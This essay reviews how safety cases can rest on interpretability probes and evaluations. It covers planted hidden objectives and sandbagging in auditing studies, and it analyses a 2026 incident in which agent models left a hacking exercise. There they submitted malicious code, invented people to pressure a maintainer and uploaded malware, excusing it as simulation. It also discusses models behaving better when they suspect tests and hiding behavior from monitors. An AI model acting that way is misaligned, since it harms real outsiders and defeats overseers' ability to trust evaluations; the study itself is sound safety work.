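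Leveson's alternative is hard to apply to AI because detailed rules work best where engineers have decades of accidents to learn from, and nobody has such a record for models that might hide their goals. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern and propose to counter it by having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. Barrett and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers also bring in outsiders to attack the case.

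People can write defeaters (objections to a safety case) just for show. A developer might list 30 weak objections, refute them all, and look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reason for dismissing each defeater and the assumption behind that reason. A reviewer can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

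Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find the worry about confirmation bias credible, but they reject some other criticisms for relying on false premises, such as that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. That may be false for railways and aircraft, but Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, say that AI developers mostly write theirs at the end. They warn that the result could be "paper safety," a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They also found a published AI template that gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In the safety engineers' view, that gap alone would be a reason to withhold approval.

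### What a strict rule would cost

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI companies will make safety cases that meet a high standard. If they build systems that beat top human experts at almost all mental work within four years, Greenblatt gives them less than a 20% chance of doing so. Even if nearly all the evidence looked favorable, Greenblatt could imagine still putting the chance that a model was scheming against its developers at about 3%. A company that wanted to lower that risk to 0.25% would then need further evidence that was about 13 times as likely if the model was safe as if it was not.

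Greenblatt also doubts that companies would stop if they failed, because a pause of several years would ruin their competitive position. Greenblatt fears that some of the tests people are designing could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they were bad.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so developers don't have to choose between writing one and collecting evidence. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the doubt about whether companies would stop, because a burden of proof constrains them only if someone can refuse approval and enforce the refusal.

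Greenblatt thinks a more responsible company often shouldn't pause, since it could use its own models to reduce the risks that less careful companies create. Safety engineers who count only the dangers of release would miss this benefit. But a company that makes this argument has switched from claiming that its model is safe enough to claiming that pausing would be worse, and it should have to support the new claim separately.

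A rule that let any doubt block approval would do further damage. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive conservatism fills cases with unnecessary evidence and can lead to the rejection of good systems. The rule would also penalize thorough testing. A company that spends six months attacking its own probe will find more doubts than one that spends an afternoon, and if each doubt counts against approval, companies will learn to test less.

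The indefeasibility criterion is milder because it lets developers ignore doubts that aren't credible or wouldn't change the conclusion, and accept some residual doubts. But someone must judge which doubts are credible, and two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a model could plausibly recognize a test. The developer should at least not be the only judge.

### The four replies under a burden of proof

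If the developer says the probe reacts to talk about deception, the regulator can refuse approval before anyone checks whether this is true. The developer can get approval only by fixing the probe and running it again, or by finding other evidence that is strong enough on its own.

A developer who replies that the model recognized the test damages the case more, because this casts doubt on every test of the model's behavior. Under Barrett and colleagues' 2026 method, reviewers check whether evidence for one part of a case weakens another, so the developer can't apply this doubt only to the failed test.

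Their questions about pathological coherence are meant to find narrowed definitions, such as redefining "hidden goal" to cover only goals that last from one conversation to the next. A developer can legitimately narrow a claim if it also narrows the use it seeks approval for. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a developer who is 90% sure that a system meets a demanding safety level to claim a lower level with 99% confidence, and lower levels generally suit less critical uses. Likewise, the developer could make the narrower claim about hidden goals and ask for approval only for single, short conversations in which the model keeps no notes. If the developer still wants the original approval, the case has a gap.

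A developer that raises the limit to 50 has to show that the new limit still separates honest models from deceptive ones. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test report stating that a system "passed N tests." Almost any system will do that eventually if its failures are ignored, so they rewrite the claim to require N successes in a row and no failures. "The probe flagged no more than 50 transcripts" could be just as easy to satisfy. Even if honest transcripts do set off 45 false alarms in every 1,000, the developer also needs to know how many flags a deceptive model would get. If it would usually get 48, a result of 50 or fewer is almost no evidence that the model is honest.

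After a refusal, the developer still has to find out whether the model has hidden goals or the probe is faulty, because a deceptive model would need to be retrained, and retraining won't fix the probe.

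## Can assumptions about interpretability be tested separately from the safety claim?

To find out whether the model or the probe is at fault, the developer needs a way to test the probe that doesn't require knowing the model's goals. All four views depend on such tests.

Researchers could check a deception probe on models they know to be deceiving, just as anyone can check a thermometer in melting ice, which is always the same temperature. Natural examples are hard to use because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains, researchers often don't know the truth about them and can't easily control for other factors. So researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether a tool finds it. They also run tools on random networks, where there is nothing to find, and compare the tools with simpler methods that might work just as well.

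### Models with a planted secret

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover this hidden objective. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The result is encouraging for auditing tools, but it covers only one model with one hidden objective, and a team that has learned the answer can't be tested on it again.

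Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted the behavior by training the model on either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, made ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any guess was right.

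The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which doesn't use the model's internals. In that tool, a helper model writes many openings, and the target model continues them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Tools that use the model's internals did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. A developer could therefore make the same tool look good or bad by choosing which planted models to test it on.

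These tests also assume that the planted flaw is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. A model passed if it showed its documented behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may be right. Sheshadri and colleagues had applied a weaker requirement, confirming that each of their 56 models showed its behavior more than the original Llama did.

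Every AuditBench model has a secret, so the agent is not penalized for suspecting all of them. This matters because an auditor can suspect a model that has no secret. In one test reported in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. When the answers came from an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk, Claude was correct only about half the time with either of two prompts.

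*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose in certain tests and gave harmless models odd habits as decoys. The other team couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart. Deception probes correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models, but they also reacted to habits such as overusing double negatives. The developer with 40 flags suspects a similar fault in its own probe, but Taylor and colleagues could confirm the fault in theirs because they knew which models were harmless.

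### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for matches that would occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, the numbers that training normally sets. Heat maps showing which parts of an image affected a network's output can still look sensible after the weights are randomized. Probes recover information from random networks with high accuracy, and other tools find features in them that appear meaningful. Even methods that intervene on a network's internals can produce explanations of random networks.

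The paper also includes a small demonstration using 300 sentences from film reviews and a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A simple probe trained on the network's activations had some success at telling positive reviews from negative ones, even though the network had learned nothing. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can pick up on the wording. A deception probe might likewise pick up on words like "fraud."

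To check for this, the developer could train the same kind of probe on a copy of its model with random weights, using the same labeled examples. Suppose the original probe sorts 85% of new examples correctly and the one on the random copy sorts 80%. Most of the original probe's success would then be possible without anything the model had learned. The developer can run this check without knowing whether the model has hidden goals, and it takes fairly little compute. If the original probe beats those from 20 random copies, the chance of doing so by luck is 1 in 21, just below the usual 5% threshold. Shuffling the labels is another control, and it doesn't require a random model.

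*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that this is a low standard. A probe that reacts to what the model has learned about spy novels would easily meet it. The paper's larger concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Networks often have spare pathways, so researchers can switch off a part that normally produces a behavior and see no change because another part takes over. Duhem's problem then applies to the interpretability tool itself. Researchers need new interventions for which the explanations predict different results, because repeating the same measurements more precisely won't solve the problem.

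### Comparison with simpler methods

A tool can find real flaws and still add nothing to a safety case if a simpler method finds them too. The best-known disappointment of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built on these features did worse than linear probes at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts of unfamiliar kinds. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

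The AuditBench results support the same conclusion. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any group of models, although they helped with some behaviors. In one of the easier models, the agent detected a hidden skepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded 15 times with a tool that writes the first words of the model's answers.

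*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on behavior that nobody had planted. The researchers ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for odd behavior and edit the prompts to find its causes. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Anyone can rerun such an experiment, so the researchers knew the effect of each edit even though they hadn't planted the behavior.

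They then asked another AI agent to predict whether an edit would change the behavior. Some versions saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three activation-reading tools, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions on either of two models, even though researchers had used all three successfully in games with planted flaws.

The result is evidence against assuming that success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones. It is weaker evidence about the developer's probe, because predicting what will change a behavior is harder than detecting the behavior. The tools usually described both the prompt feature and the behavior, but one tool explicitly stated that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues also let the tools read activations but not alter them. A probe might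 still detect natural deception, but that needs a separate test.

### Do planted flaws stand in for natural ones?

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a flaw in a model often damages the rest of it. Two of the models they examined showed their planted behavior 71% of the time, but one of the two also kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. They also tried the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point toward, on 19 models. It tended to reveal more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a damaged model can make a tool look worse than it is.

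There may also be an opposite effect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on narrow material changes a small, readable part of a model, so planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, which could be more spread out. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so a regulator can't correct for the gap by adding or subtracting a few percentage points.

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on it. Suppose a probe flags 90% of planted deceivers and 5% of honest models. Let t be the probability that this performance carries over to natural deception, and suppose that otherwise the probe flags 5% of models whatever their goals. The chance that a naturally deceptive model gets a clean result is then:

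0.1t + 0.95(1 − t)

For an honest model, the chance of a clean result is 0.95. If the core claim starts at 0.9, a clean result raises it to 0.99 when t is 1, but only to 0.94 when t is 0.5. To reach the 0.95 that the regulator in the earlier example required, t has to be at least about 0.59. At that value, an alarm would lower the core claim to 0.45. A developer who needs the carry-over to win approval therefore can't dismiss an alarm because its model is a natural one.

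A developer might also use the gap to excuse a tool's failure to find a planted flaw, by saying the flaw was unrealistic. This can be fair if the developer says what was unrealistic. If planting the flaw damaged the model, for example, someone can plant it again with less damage and rerun the tool. Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by using a gentler training method and blending the altered model with the original. If the developer is right, the tool should find the flaw in the less damaged model, so a second failure would be evidence against the excuse.

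A developer can use the gap between planted and natural flaws to excuse any failed test only if it may claim that natural flaws differ in some way it can't specify. Tests on planted flaws can't check that claim, because planted flaws aren't natural. A regulator could reject the excuse for that reason, or accept it and also disregard every success on planted flaws.

In one respect, the probe's validity can't be separated from the core claim. A deceptive model might have learned to keep its activations from looking deceptive, so the probe would fail because the model has hidden goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that if developers use a monitor's output as a training signal, the model may learn to hide bad behavior rather than stop it. A developer that has trained its model against the probe should therefore not treat the probe's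 record on other models as independent evidence. To test the probe, it would need to plant flaws in models that have gone through the same training.

### The argument over falsifiable interpretability

In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos complained that much interpretability research built intuitions but neglected hypotheses that an experiment could refute. A heat map of the words a model attended to, for instance, might help someone picture what the model does, but it doesn't predict anything that could turn out false.

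Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) take up this complaint in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think methods that intervene on a model's internals come closer to this standard, because researchers can say beforehand what an intervention should do. But many of the features researchers find affect several behaviors at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

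Lee and colleagues also give an example of a translation model trained on data in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. It might respond to "doctor," which would suggest that the model is biased, or to "male," which would not. Researchers can't tell which from the training data, but they could by testing the model on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. The developer could likewise test whether its probe responds to deceiving or to talk about deception by using examples that contain one without the other.

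In practice, many people don't know how to make such checks. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining models. Not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a challenge for 44.1%, and 23.5% had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. The survey is small, but the study's review of 617 conference papers found a similar pattern, with 77% proposing new methods and only 11% formally defining what an explanation should achieve. A language model classified the papers, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of questions.

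One objection is that fields often find useful methods before they have good theory, as happened with deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had clear measures of progress from the start, and explanation methods don't. Another concern is that strict standards could stifle exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposals because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. That seems right for research, but a safety case shouldn't rely on an untested hypothesis.

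### The dispute over neurons

Interpretability researchers are revising some of their background assumptions. Many had concluded that individual neurons, the units in a network that each output a single number, mix unrelated concepts, and they built sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this mixing from superposition, which is one explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap.

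In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Some of the best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.

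As Cammarata says, the 90% figure is hard to refute because it depends on what counts as one job. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron branched out from detecting the letters "iy" to "diy" and later to "do it yourself," which doesn't contain the sequence "iy." With enough imagination, someone could connect almost any two jobs this way. Cammarata's account makes a firmer prediction that a neuron's new jobs should grow out of its existing ones during training. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, followed some of the least readable neurons, and reports that their jobs did develop this way.

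*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports more specific tests. It names three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be a poor unit of study and checks each one in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs studied to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That may be easy for a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example. A harder test was to write new text from the descriptions, and some of it made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, or pieces of text. This is the kind of success that Worrall wanted from a revised theory, because the researchers could not have used the new text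 to write the descriptions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested the old assumption in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two unrelated things, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but it adds the name "John" both times. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

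This partly changes what "mixing concepts" means. Popper would ask whether the new meaning leads to new tests, and it did. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find planted behaviors.

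Outside tests have produced more mixed results. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 for each token. Anyone explaining a large model's answer may therefore have to understand a great many neurons, though this doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of the 90% figure.

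There is also older contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, individual neurons gave worse explanations than combinations of neurons. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's old design, as with InceptionV1. If so, the same comparison on a modern image network should favor individual neurons, which someone could test.

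The new assumption has some support when a safety case uses it to understand neurons, but not yet when the case uses it to detect hidden goals. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally wanted interpretability to catch unexpected behavior. A good description of how a neuron behaves on ordinary text may not cover the unusual situations in which a hidden goal would matter.

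### What would settle the question

The developer could answer much of the question with planted flaws alone. It could be 95% confident that its probe catches at least 90% of planted deceivers if the probe caught 29 out of 29. It could be equally confident that the probe wrongly flags no more than 5% of honest models if the probe flagged none of 59. These figures hold only if the models are independent samples of the relevant kinds. AuditBench's 56 models share only 14 behaviors, so they would provide less evidence than 56 independent models.

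Someone other than the probe's makers should build the test models, using several training methods and including decoys. Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a pass. Random networks and simpler detectors should go through the same test. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar separation between testers and designers for safeguards against misuse, so that the people attacking a safeguard don't share its designers' blind spots.

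Testing whether the results carry over to natural flaws takes longer. Before releasing a model, the developer could give an outside body a sealed list of predictions about the model's behavior, made with its interpretability tools. As users and auditors discover problems, the outside body could compare them with the list. It would also have to check some predictions at random, because a tool that predicted every possible fault would match every problem found, however many of its predictions were wrong. Evidence about hidden goals would accumulate slowly, since people may rarely be able to confirm them. The comparison could start with more common faults, such as flattery and invented citations, which people can check for without examining the model's activations.

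## Can a bad evaluation result be blamed on the test?

Even after proving that its probe works, a developer can still say that the model recognized the test and played along. Developers can say this about almost any failed evaluation, with or without a probe. A model that thought it was in a simulation may have seen no harm in what it did. Good results are also open to doubt, because a model that knew it was being tested may have behaved better than it otherwise would.

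A developer can blame a failed test on how the model interpreted its situation only if the model's behavior depends on that interpretation. If it does, the same doubt applies to the model's good results, so the developer also needs to know how the model interpreted its situation in the tests it passed.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, each model worked as an agent, taking many steps on its own to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

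On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They found that in 10 of the runs, agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

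AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without breaking the rules. The evaluators also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because they hadn't thought models with alignment training would need that instruction. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

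At first, AISI couldn't say how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional scenario. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas," so it may have thought they were characters in the exercise.

### Testing the excuse

This excuse can be tested, because if Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it took them for a character, it should stop when it learns they are a real person. In October, AISI tested this and published the results with UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

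Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so researchers can change the information an agent has by editing the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the responses so that nothing reached the real internet.

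With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer, after about four additions it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In another 25 replays, they added a section that told it not to attack, and it still attacked in three.

So Mythos 5 had the information and could state what followed from it, but attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was engaging in "motivated reasoning." They list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used 14. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file that the maintainer kept for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be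 an outsider. Occasionally it took agreement between independent sources as a sign of a well-made simulation. Popper would have called this an immunizing stratagem, since disagreement between the sources would also have suggested a simulation.

The replays were themselves simulations, so the result could still be blamed on the test. If Mythos 5 had recognized them as simulations, the added statements would not have mattered. Its answers to direct questions suggest it had not, but these are only self-reports. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognized simulations too often. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended partly on the question. Six of seven models showed a gap when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but only three showed clear evidence of one when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

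### When Claude had been told it was in a simulation

Anthropic had a stronger reason to blame the test in four incidents of its own. In each, the company had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic said in July that three of these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. The company withdrew this explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

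In the most serious of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received from the internet, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident.

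Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Adding signs of a simulation didn't significantly change its behavior either.

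The excuse had more support in one version of the test. When Anthropic added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of which systems were in scope also worked, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old. This may explain why AISI's 16 additions, which were in a summary of earlier work, had so little effect.

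In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. So a mistake about authorization explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, though Anthropic still considers the behavior reckless because the model rarely checked its assumption. A developer can't assume the same explanation holds for another model, since a similar one failed for Mythos 5.

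Anthropic treated the British incident as more than a simple misunderstanding. Its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October as AISI's investigation, found that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

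### Doubts about the good results

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They then read the models' reasoning to find out why the models didn't do so in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
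| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic improved its models' alignment or the models got better at noticing such tests. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score, but it mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further.

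XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. In its September assessment, Anthropic had offered some evidence that training was responsible. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of that training. But in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated. The rate for Mythos 5 was about 80%. Anthropic could fairly say that the 30% rate might not carry over to real situations, but then the improvement from 80% might not either.

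A model may behave worse or better in a test than in real use, depending on what it believes about the test. If it thinks the people in the test are simulated, it may see no reason to hold back. If it thinks someone is checking its alignment, it has a reason to behave well, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models with this suspicion generally didn't attack. A developer therefore can't excuse bad results and still trust good ones just by arguing that models always behave at least as well in real use. The developer would have to show which belief the model had in each test.

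The 40 flags show how this can weaken the safety case. Suppose the developer finds that the model recognized the test in 400 of the 1,000 transcripts, and that 36 of the 40 flags are in those 400. The other 600 contain only four flags, about what an honest model would produce, so the excuse looks plausible. But suppose the safety case also cites 500 staged opportunities for sabotage, none of which the model took. If those were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that the model commits sabotage in fewer than 0.6% of such situations. If the model recognized 450 of them as tests, the same excuse rules those out, and with only 50 left the limit rises to about 6%.

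A model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't make its bad behavior harmless, because models sometimes believe this during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's published report on the model and its tests, which gives a 0.76% rate of simulation awareness in the company's internal use. At that rate, the model would think it was in a simulation in 7,600 of every million real tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

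### How evaluators measure and change awareness

The simplest way to measure awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for statements about being in a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs in AISI's 100 exercises, but when the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The 2% may be too low because models don't write down everything that affects their behavior, and the 45% may be too high because the question is itself a hint.

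Evaluators also have to decide what counts as awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues counted runs in which a model only considered that the responses it was getting might be fabricated separately from runs in which it stated that they were. GPT-6 Astra stated this in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

Researchers can also check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's figure that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. To compare Mythos 5's statements with its internal state, Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in ordinary language and another that measures how strongly they point toward a particular word.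 The results weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation. But Anthropic warns that the first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second scores only one word at a time.

None of these measurements shows whether awareness of being tested caused a good result. To find out, researchers have to change that awareness, either by making the test more realistic or by changing the model's activations directly. For the second method, they find a pattern of activations that is stronger when the model recognizes a test, subtract it while the model works, and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehavior became more common.

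If behavior gets worse, the developer should trust the original result less. However, the subtracted pattern might also have represented something else, such as general caution, so researchers should repeat the experiment with random patterns of the same strength. If behavior stays the same, either the model behaves well whether or not it recognizes a test, or the subtraction didn't remove its awareness. To tell which, the developer needs a measure of awareness it already has reason to trust.

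### When evaluations and interpretability support each other

Behavior alone can't provide such a measure, because two models may behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows. Developers therefore turn to interpretability, but their reasoning can become circular. A developer may say that its evaluation results are reliable because an internal detector found no sign that the model recognized the tests, and that the detector is reliable because it did well on earlier evaluations. But researchers labeled the transcripts from those evaluations "aware" or "unaware" according to what the model wrote. If a model recognizes tests without mentioning it, those labels are wrong, and the detector has learned to repeat the mistake.

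If a detector is trained on labels from the evaluations, the two kinds of evidence look stronger together than they are. Suppose the evaluations miss 10% of dangerous models and the detector also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of dangerous models get past both. But the detector may miss exactly the same models as the evaluations, in which case 10% get past both.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and serious recklessness. It reports that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's investigators had made much the same mistake in July. A second check adds little if it relies on the same misleading account as the first. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this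 kind of behavior.

Evaluations and interpretability can legitimately support each other if some of the evidence is independent of both. Researchers can get such evidence by planting evaluation awareness in a model, as Santos-Grueiro did in a small one. Because they know what signal they trained the model to respond to, they can check whether an awareness detector reacts to that signal without questioning the model. They would still need to show that the detector works on awareness that nobody planted.

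Real incidents also provide outside evidence. Anthropic knows from its records that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, so it could compare the model's statements with the facts. An incident can also reveal which earlier good results were misleading. Anthropic says its pre-release testing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The company had never used a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. That gap in testing would have existed even if no model had ever recognized a test.

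### What would settle a disputed result

Suppose a model attacks an outsider in 60% of runs, and its developer says the model took the outsider for a simulated character. The developer and its critics can each write down a prediction before anyone reruns the test, this time with clear evidence that the outsider is real. If the developer is right, the attack rate should fall sharply, perhaps to 5%. If the critics are right, it should stay near 60%. In 20 independent runs, the developer would expect about one attack and the critics about 12, so even this small experiment would almost always show whose prediction was closer.

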